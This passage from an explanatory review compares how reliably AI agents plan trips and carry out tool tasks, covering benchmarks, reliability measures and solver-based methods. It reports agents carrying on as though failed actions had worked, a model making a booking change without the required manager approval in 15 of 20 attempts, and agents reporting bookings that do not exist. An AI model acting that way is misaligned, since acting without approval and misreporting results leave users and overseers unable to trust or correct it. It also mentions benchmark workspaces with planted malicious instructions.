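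On average across 14 models, about 80% of failures fell into a broad category in which the agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful look-up. Sometimes the agent carried on as though the action had worked. Li and colleagues used fixed rules to categorize the failures, so the categories describe what went wrong in the record and may not identify the cause.

An agent can also make the same mistake fairly consistently. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* describes a traveller who asks to change a $1,450 hotel booking to a cheaper room, a change that requires a manager's approval. Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts.

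### Twelve measures of reliability

Success rates leave out much of what users want to know about an agent, such as whether it will cope with a reworded request. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four aspects of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and breaks them into twelve measures.

| Aspect | Measure | What it compares or counts |
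|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure on repeated runs |
| | Mix of actions | How often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | The sequence of actions |
| | Resources | Time, money and calls used |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with and without tool failures |
| | Environment | Accuracy before and after changes to data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Prompt | Accuracy on original and reworded requests |
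| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Confidence in successes and in failures |
| | Brier score | Confidence in each run and its outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm severity | How serious the broken rules are |

The study first appeared in February 2026, and an updated version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models answered 165 questions from GAIA, a test that involves web browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. They also attempted 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them. A wrong answer key can make a correct agent fail every time, which lowers pass^k and makes the agent look overconfident.

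Each model attempted each task five times. Where possible, the researchers turned off random word choice, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences between computations. They scored outcome consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04.

Overall reliability, the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, rose more slowly than accuracy over these two years. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, the study's public results page, describes moderate gains on structured tasks and hardly any on open-ended ones.

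Part of this difference comes from how the score works. Most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, so those could hardly improve. An agent that always fails is also perfectly consistent, and its consistency score drops when it starts to succeed occasionally. This may also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

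Agents scored high on handling tool faults in this study, but these faults differed from the silent failures that did damage in PlanBench-XL. About 90% were explicit, such as timeouts and error messages, and none was a plausible but wrong price. They were also rare, because the test program itself retried the 20% of calls it picked for a fault. By its published procedure, only about 2% of all calls would have ended in a fault that the agent could see. Rewording the request caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where several models lost a good deal of accuracy.

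Agents tended to choose similar actions on each run but in a different order. Suppose an agent planning the Vienna trip searches for flights, hotels and museums on one run, and for museums, hotels and flights on the next. The mix of actions is identical and scores 1, but the order scores 0.33 because two of the three positions differ. Two runs with the same order must have the same mix, but runs with the same mix can differ in order, so we should expect some gap between the two scores. A different order is harmless if the agent is only searching, but it matters if one run checks for seats before cancelling a flight and another cancels first.

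### Knowing which plans to trust

A traveller could cope with an inconsistent agent if it indicated which plans were doubtful. Calibration and discrimination measure two parts of this ability. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate; for example, plans given 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen correct plan has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half.

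Suppose three agents each plan 100 trips and get 70 right.

- **Agent A** gives every plan 70% confidence.
- **Agent B** gives 60 plans 90% confidence, and 54 of them are correct. It gives the other 40 plans 40% confidence, and 16 of them are correct.
- **Agent C** gives every correct plan 99% confidence and every faulty one 95%.

| Agent | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
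| A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| C | about 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a traveller choose which plans to check. With agent B, a traveller who checked only the 40 doubtful plans would find 24 of the 30 faulty ones. Agent C separates correct plans from faulty ones perfectly, but the plans it gives 95% confidence are always wrong, so anyone who took that figure literally would accept faulty plans. The Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, reflects both calibration and the ability to separate correct plans from faulty ones.

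After every task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration improved noticeably in newer models, particularly Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. A newer agent may therefore estimate its overall success rate better without being any better at identifying which tasks it failed.

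Even the improvement on τ-bench was modest. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better when just their most confident answers were accepted. For the other models, this was no better than accepting answers at random. With 26 tasks and five runs of each, small differences between models are uncertain. An agent that can't recognise when it is likely to fail will struggle to decide when to decline a task or ask for help.

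### Everyday tasks with messy files

*ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, November 2026) tests newer models on everyday work. It reports 53,100 runs on 100 tasks, using 12 models at three levels of reasoning and five harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its files and tools. The task designers drew on more than 10 million user requests and placed each task among messy files and conflicting sources. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate, 62.5%, and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 61.4% at about a sixth of the estimated cost per attempt.

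The harness made little difference, with averages ranging from 42.9% for Claude Code to 45.2% for OpenClaw. The OpenClaw Foundation led the project and so tested its own harness against competitors, but its 2.3-point lead over Claude Code is too small to matter much. The foundation's announcement, *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026), describes the tasks as based on patterns in real, anonymised interactions.

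Faisal (2026) reports in *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* that 15.7% of all attempts failed at least one safety check. This is an average over strong and weak models, so it can't be read as the rate for GPT-6 Astra. Some workspaces also contain planted malicious instructions, which ordinary users would meet less often.

Many agents found the information they needed but didn't use it. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that 51% of failures involved leaving out information, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected it. So in about 44% of all failures, the agent probably didn't need to search more.

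Rubio-Licht also reports that GPT-6 Astra's score was 75% in one test and fell to 49% when the testers repeated it twice, but doesn't define either figure. The model may have solved 75% of tasks at least once and 49% all three times, since the average of 62.5% lies between the two figures and the total number of runs fits three attempts per task for nearly every combination of model, harness and reasoning level.

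### Which of these tasks require looking for facts?

Most tasks in these tests require some information gathering, but to different degrees:

- **τ-bench and ThinkingBox** often require the agent to query a database and question the user. Still, in a sample of 15,000 ThinkingBox conversations, 39% contained no further reply from the simulated user after the opening request. In some of these, the agent may have found everything in the records, and in others it may have failed to ask.
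- **GAIA** mostly requires searching the web or reading files. A mathematical problem that already contains all its numbers requires reasoning but little searching.
- **ShellBench** includes reconciling expenses and booking venues, where an agent has to find the right facts among outdated or conflicting ones. Sorting files probably depends less on searching, because the agent already has the material and mainly has to read and organise it.

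Few of these tasks resemble planning a trip of several days with a budget and opening hours, so their scores can't predict how consistently an agent would plan one. They also don't show how much of the inconsistency comes from searching. To find out, researchers could run the same tasks repeatedly while giving agents all the relevant information at the start. If agents then succeeded on every run of many more tasks, differences in what they found when searching would be a major source of the variation.

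### When several plans are valid

A good planner need not produce the same plan twice. The Vienna traveller can fly at 9:30 or at 11:00 and stay in either of two hotels, and different combinations may meet all ten constraints. This variation isn't a fault, and pass^k doesn't count it as one as long as the scoring accepts every valid plan.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues avoided the problem in τ-bench by writing each task to have only one correct final database. Li and colleagues did the same and excluded cases with several defensible outcomes. In both, an agent can take any route to the correct result, but any other result counts as an error. This makes the scores clear but leaves out the open choices that make up much of trip planning. DeepPlanning's travel tasks come closer to that kind of planning because they accept any itinerary that passes the checks, so repeated runs of them could measure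 reliability without penalising variety.

The objection applies more strongly to the scores for the mix and order of actions. These fall whenever an agent takes a different route, even if every route works. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that variety is useful in brainstorming and can help an agent get around obstacles. They suggest omitting these scores when flexibility matters more than following a fixed procedure.

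Variation among valid results can still cause problems. If the rules leave room for discretion, an agent may give a refund to one customer and refuse it to another in the same situation, and the company may have to explain why. A traveller who has already booked the flights and then asks the agent to move the museum visit needs a plan that keeps those flights, even if a plan with different ones would also stay within €600. In that case, the scoring should treat the existing bookings as constraints.

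## Which changes to the agent give better plans?

The largest gains have come from using a conventional program to combine the facts into a plan. On TravelPlanner, this raised the share of fully correct plans above 90% with GPT-4, which almost never succeeds there on its own. Prompting agents to search more helps most when the environment doesn't behave as the agent assumes.

### Testing assumptions before planning

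An agent can find out how its surroundings behave before it relies on them. InfoSeeker, which Fang and Ke released in October 2025, separates this testing from work on the task:

1. The model writes a few test actions, under instructions to learn about the environment and not to pursue the goal yet.
2. The agent carries them out, and the model summarises what they revealed.
3. The model writes a plan that uses the summary, and the agent follows it.
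4. If the plan fails, the model designs new tests to find out why, and the cycle repeats.

If a robot arm always stops one unit to the right of where it is sent, an agent that plans immediately will miss the target and may try one new route after another. InfoSeeker sends the arm to several positions, compares them with where the arm stops, and corrects its later commands.

Fang and Ke tested this on robot control, paint mixing and block stacking, each in an ordinary version and one or more altered versions. Every method could take up to 100 steps per task, including the steps InfoSeeker used for its tests. The table compares InfoSeeker with the best of four other methods on each altered task.

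| Altered task | Gemini 2.0 Flash: best other method | Gemini 2.0 Flash: InfoSeeker | GPT-4o: best other method | GPT-4o: InfoSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm with a constant error | 6% | 80% | 12% | 22% |
| Robot whose direction commands are reversed | 18% | 46% | 8% | 44% |
| Paint container that may be dirty | 60% | 80% | 76% | 78% |
| Paint tubes with wrong labels | 6% | 14% | 10% | 36% |
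| One stack of blocks, contents of the store unknown | 22% | 62% | 20% | 34% |
| Several stacks, contents of the store unknown | 36% | 34% | 50% | 26% |

The headline gain of 74 percentage points is for one model in the first row. Averaged over the six tasks, InfoSeeker beat the best other method by 28 points with Gemini and about 11 with GPT-4o. With several stacks of blocks, it did worse than the best alternative, mostly because the model drew wrong or irrelevant conclusions from its tests.

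Warning the model that something may be wrong doesn't explain the whole gain. When Fang and Ke gave the other methods InfoSeeker's description of the uncertainty, the best of them reached 28% on the single stack, compared with InfoSeeker's 62%. Testing didn't slow the agent down overall. With one minute per attempt instead of a step limit, InfoSeeker succeeded 98% of the time on that task, compared with 62% for the best alternative.

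On TravelPlanner, InfoSeeker produced only about one more correct plan in 180, probably partly because TravelPlanner's tools work as described, so testing them reveals little. InfoSeeker did detect that "Washington" in a request could mean the state or the capital, but an agent that resolves this still has to fit flights, rooms and meals into a budget.

InfoSeeker also prompts the model to reset the environment after each test. A robot can do this by moving its arm back, but a booking agent can't undo the purchase of a non-refundable ticket, so it would have to limit its tests to searches. It could compare the search tool's price for one Vienna hotel with the price on the hotel's own website before trusting the tool for other hotels.

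An agent can also use a failed plan to decide what to search for next. ATLAS, the system by Choi and colleagues, searches again when its checker finds that no valid plan is possible, but first a "search advisor" identifies what is missing. In one case, none of the hotels found in the chosen cities both offered a private room and accepted young children, so the advisor suggested searching another city.

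This approach produced the gain from 31.1% to 44.4% on TravelPlanner described earlier. In another test, with live web search and users who changed their requests, ATLAS produced fully correct plans 84% of the time, compared with 59% for ReAct. The approach requires a longer chain of model calls, since each new search can lead to several more rounds of planning and checking. The checker is a language model, so it can wrongly conclude that no plan exists and send the agent on an unnecessary search.

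### Keeping the agent's beliefs outside the model

A language agent normally has to work out the state of its environment from a growing transcript. The Belief-State Engine, which Chattopadhayay and Halder tested in September 2026, does this in a separate program that stores a probability for every possible state and updates it after each observation. The language model receives only the current probabilities, not the transcript, and chooses the next action.

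The tiger problem shows how an update works. A tiger is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door, and listening indicates the correct side 85% of the time.

1. **Predict.** The program first allows for any change the action may have caused. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the probabilities stay at 0.5 and 0.5.
2. **Weigh.** The agent hears the tiger on the left. The program multiplies each probability by the chance of that sound: 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 for left and 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 for right.
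3. **Rescale.** The two numbers add up to 0.5. Dividing by this total gives 0.85 for left and 0.15 for right.

The prediction step matters when the world can change between observations. If the Vienna agent is 88% sure that a hotel has a room, and a free room has a 10% chance of selling each hour, its belief should fall to about 79% after an hour, before it searches again.

With GPT-4o choosing the actions, the engine's agent opened the right door in 38 of 40 games. An agent that kept notes on its beliefs in ordinary language did so in 32, as did one that saw only the latest observation. Both opened a door immediately in every game, relying on a single sound. The engine's agent listened 1.45 more times on average. Explicit probabilities seem to have led it to wait for more evidence, while written notes did not have that effect.

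This result is modest. In a separate run with the same settings, the engine's agent won only 21 of 25 games (84%). On a larger task with 64 states, probing a computer network for weaknesses, the agent with written notes had the highest average score, but the three agents' results varied too much to show a real difference between them. The engine's agent also used more tokens, about 1,270 per tiger game compared with 249 for the agent with notes.

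Chattopadhayay and Halder designed a comparison with six alternatives but had the resources to run only two, and neither was ReAct. A classical planner would also have been a strong baseline, because the best policy for the tiger problem is a simple counting rule that needs no language model.

The engine's biggest practical limitation is that someone must tell it how often each observation is wrong and how the world changes. The tiger problem's definition includes these numbers, but nobody supplies them for a hotel search. Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that the updates are correct for the model of the world the program receives, including these numbers, and they acknowledge that nothing is guaranteed if that model is wrong. Even with correct probabilities, the language model can choose a poor action.

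### Handing the constraints to a solver

A language model is good at understanding a request, and a solver is good at checking combinations. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, divided the work accordingly. They used an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. Their method has four stages:

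1. The language model turns the request into steps written in plain English.
2. It turns each step into computer code. Some of the code calls the search tools, and the rest states the constraints.
3. The solver looks for a combination of options that satisfies every constraint.
4. The language model writes up the solver's result as an itinerary.

The model learns the format from three worked examples. One might pair the step "the first journey is on the first day and the last is on the third" with the matching line of code. Given a five-day trip to two cities, the model writes a similar line for three journeys and lets the middle one fall on any day between the other two.

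For the Vienna trip, let F be the return fare and H the price of the hotel per night. With €150 for food, tickets and local transport, the budget becomes

F + 2H + 150 ≤ 600

Other lines would require a departure after nine, a private room and a museum visit on a day other than Monday. If the flights cost €230, the solver can accept only hotels that charge at most €110 a night. The solver counts both nights because the number 2 is in the formula, but the model could have left that number out when translating the request.

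With GPT-4, this solver-based method produced fully correct plans for 93.3% of TravelPlanner's validation requests and 93.9% of its test requests. The stronger model o1-preview reached 10% by itself when given all the facts. LLM-Modulo, in which programs check each plan and return it to the model for correction, reached 20% with GPT-4-Turbo and 65% with o1-preview. So the solver helped considerably more than repeated checking and correction.

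### Did the solver receive the facts in advance?

Hao and colleagues had the language model write code that collected the facts through search tools for cities, flights, distances, restaurants, attractions and accommodation, as *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* also notes. Because the model got the facts this way rather than receiving them directly, the 93.9% doesn't belong with the scores from the full-information condition.

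But the task was easier than a ReAct agent's. The worked examples showed which searches a trip requires and how to use the results, so the model mostly had to reproduce a known procedure. A ReAct agent has to decide what to look up as it goes, and it can stop too early or lose a result. Choi and colleagues similarly object that the method searches for facts but assumes that all the constraints are known in advance.

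The systems in the table differ in how much the language model has to discover. *TriFlow* (2025) first retrieves the relevant records, then builds the itinerary with a rule-based checker supervising.

| System | How it finds the facts | Where the constraints come from | Fully correct plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Code modelled on worked examples | The request and the worked examples | 93.9% (test) |
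| TriFlow | A separate retrieval stage | The request and fixed rules | 96.7% on easy requests, 95.0% on medium, 80.0% on hard |
| ATLAS | A ReAct agent, which searches again if planning fails | A language model infers them | 44.4% (validation) |

The systems also use different models and sets of requests, so the table can't show how much each design choice contributes. But part of the first two systems' advantage probably comes from rules people had already worked out.

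*State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) takes this furthest. Before the model chooses a flight, hotel or restaurant, a program removes every option that would fail one of the official scorer's checks. It keeps only options that appear in the benchmark's reference data, suit the user's requests, fit the other means of transport, don't repeat an earlier restaurant or attraction, and cost no more than the remaining budget. If no option is left, the program reports which filter removed the last one, and the system plans again.

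This design makes sense for a company that knows its own rules. But a high TravelPlanner score then partly measures how well the designers encoded the benchmark. A real traveller doesn't supply a complete list of checks, and there is no reference table of correct hotel prices.

Hao and colleagues provide some evidence that their method can handle new problems. Without new worked examples, it found the best solution in an average of 89.0% of cases across four other kinds of task: picking blocks, allocating jobs, planning a salesman's route and organising a warehouse. Newer models can also translate harder problems. When given a solver and all the facts, GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.03 of the ideal loss on Ask2Decide.

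A solver also helps when a request is impossible, because it can identify a set of constraints that can't all hold. The language model can then discuss those constraints with the user. In one case, the solver found no flight between St. Petersburg and Rockford, so the model searched for other destinations and suggested one. Such suggestions led to a workable plan for an average of 81.6% of the impossible requests in one small set and 91.7% in another. The two sets had 51 requests in total.

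Most of the effort goes into preparation, because someone has to write the worked examples and the code that connects the tools to the solver. Solving can also be slow. Hao and colleagues allowed up to 30 minutes per request, because some trips have an enormous number of possible combinations and very few valid ones.

TriFlow avoids an exhaustive search by making the main decisions early and never breaking a constraint it has already met. This may explain its lower score on hard requests, because an early choice sometimes leaves a problem that the system can't fix without undoing that choice.

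### Merging several plans into one

Translating a whole task into constraints is difficult when the agent can't list all its options beforehand. Jeong, Kim and Lee (February 2026), in *TAPE*, use a solver to choose among steps that the language model has proposed instead:

1. The model writes several complete plans, usually four.
2. It merges points where different plans reach the same situation. The result is a graph, a map of situations connected by actions.
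3. It estimates what each action will use up and which situations achieve the goal.
4. A solver picks the best path through the graph that stays within the budget.
5. The software lets the model output only the next action on that path.
6. After each action, the system compares the new situation with the predicted one. If they differ, it starts again from step 1.

Merging can produce a plan that the model never wrote. The solver can join a good first half of one plan to a good second half of another if the first half ends where the second begins.

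If the model proposes a bad action with probability ε, at least one of d independent proposals in the graph is good with probability 1 − εᵈ. A perfect solver would pick a good one, so with ε = 0.5 the error rate would in theory fall from 50% with one proposal to 25% with two and about 6% with four.

In practice, the improvement was smaller. Jeong and colleagues measured it on Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a box in the wrong corner is permanently stuck. They allowed only two more moves than the shortest solution. With GPT-4.1-mini, ReAct planned a bad move 50.7% of the time and TAPE 36.7%. The same model writes all the proposals, so they aren't independent, and the solver relies on that model's estimates of where each action leads.

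Even so, TAPE solved 46% of the puzzles, compared with 5% for ReAct and 17% for an agent that wrote one plan and then followed it. It also eliminated cases where the model planned one move and made another, which accounted for 8.3% of ReAct's moves. Generating more plans doesn't fully explain the difference, because the other agents reached only 8% and 22% when they also sampled four plans at each step and took the best.

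The solver's contribution is less clear. When Jeong and colleagues let the language model choose the path instead, the success rate fell from 46% to 42%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The rate fell to 36% when the model could choose its actions freely, and to 38% without the comparison with the predicted situation. With all three features removed, it was 11%.

TAPE did worse with eight plans than with four, perhaps because the model made more mistakes when merging them. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to write several plans and build a graph before it acts, and do so again whenever something unexpected happens.

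### A planner that directs language agents

A conventional planner can also supervise language agents while they carry out a plan. *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents* (Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with travel bookings. The planner, Fast Downward, writes an outline, such as flight, taxi, hotel. For each item, a language agent running on Gemma4-31B looks up the options and books one. The agent also receives the budget and the later steps, so it can choose a flight that suits the hotel's check-in time.

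After each booking, a monitor checks the result and responds according to the type of failure:

- **The agent booked nothing.** It tries again.
- **The agent booked something other than the planned item**, perhaps to save money. The system keeps the booking and plans the remaining steps around it.
- **The times conflict**, for example because the taxi reaches the hotel long after check-in. The system removes the last booking and makes a new plan.

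Unlike making a complete plan in advance, this doesn't require the planner to know every fare before it starts. But removing a booking is harmless only if the traveller can cancel it. The demonstration also has no remedy if the early bookings use so much of the budget that the traveller can't afford any remaining option.

Daneshi and colleagues report no success rates, so the demonstration shows only that such a system can work. They also point out that the system relies on language agents to report the state of the world, and that those reports may be wrong. If an agent reports a booking that doesn't exist, the planner may plan the rest of the trip around it.

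### Training the model to plan with tools

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, whereas the changes above add software around it. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores each result, and training makes the decisions that led to high scores more likely.

The strongest evidence that training improves plans comes from the study by Wu, Sun and colleagues described earlier, in which training raised the TravelPlanner score of a model with 7 billion parameters from 0.1% to 62.8%. The comparison is fair because the model used the same tools before and after training. A small model can therefore learn to search and plan much better, although the solver-based method scored higher without any training.

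Users who can't train a model can still turn on its reasoning mode, which greatly improved some models' results on DeepPlanning.

It is much less certain whether trained skills carry over to new tools. A model trained on TravelPlanner may score well there partly because it has learned that benchmark's own rules, which would be useless for scheduling nurses. A good test would be to train a model on one set of tools and try it on others, such as DeepPlanning's train and hotel searches or the changing tool collections in Δτ-Bench.

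On the more realistic travel benchmark in *RETAIL* (2025), the best system produced fully correct plans only 2.72% of the time, even though it used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on example solutions. Whether a plan passed depended most closely on the hotel type and the sites the user had asked for, followed by timing and the choice of real places. This shows that training a model of this size doesn't guarantee good results on harder trips. It doesn't measure transfer, because the training used examples instead of rewards.

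Training also depends on the program that scores the plans. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), which divides the planning among several agents, describes two ways to check a TravelPlanner itinerary. The faster check, meant for training, uses the data held by the system's own tools, while the other looks up names and prices in the original database. If the tools' data were wrong, the faster check would reward plans that repeated the error.

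### What happens when the facts are wrong

A solver guarantees only that a plan works for the facts it receives. If it received the outdated hotel price of €95 a night, it would correctly calculate that the Vienna trip fits the budget, even though it would have rejected the hotel at the true price. The solver doesn't catch the error, and its approval may make the plan seem more trustworthy.

A solver helps an agent more if the agent already searches well, as the two imaginary agents from the section on theory show. Both deliver a correct plan 55% of the time, but the first has all the facts it needs in 90% of cases and the second in only 60%. Suppose a perfect solver takes over the planning, and each agent still succeeds by luck in 10% of the cases where a fact is missing. The first agent then improves to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 91%, and the second only to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 64%.

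The high solver scores on TravelPlanner don't test this weakness, because its database returns accurate records. Three of the other methods have faced some kind of fault:

- **InfoSeeker** faced faults that looked normal. The mislabelled paint tubes are the closest match to a wrong hotel price, since a label is also a piece of information that the agent would usually accept. InfoSeeker did better than the other methods there, but it still failed 86% of the time with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 64% with GPT-4o.
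- **The Belief-State Engine** handled unreliable observations, but it knew exactly how unreliable they were, and their errors were independent, unlike those of a search that keeps reading the same outdated record.
- **TAPE** did better than ReAct with search tools that ranged from fast and inaccurate to slow and accurate, and with arithmetic tools that sometimes failed. However, the formal description of its planning state records whether a call succeeded and how much budget remains, but not the value it returned. A call that successfully returned €95 would probably match the prediction, and TAPE would carry on.

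Verified tool calls and isolated planning, the two defences discussed earlier, were also designed to handle faults, but neither would catch a false price that looked plausible. The hybrid agents that become cautious after a failure would detect it only when the traveller checked in at the hotel.

A solver could nevertheless help an agent decide which facts to check again. The Vienna plan totals €570, which leaves €30 to spare, so the trip exceeds the budget if the hotel charges more than €110 a night. That is only €15 above the reported price, so it is worth checking a second source before the agent books. If a museum ticket costs €5 more than expected, the trip still fits the budget, so the agent could leave that price unchecked.
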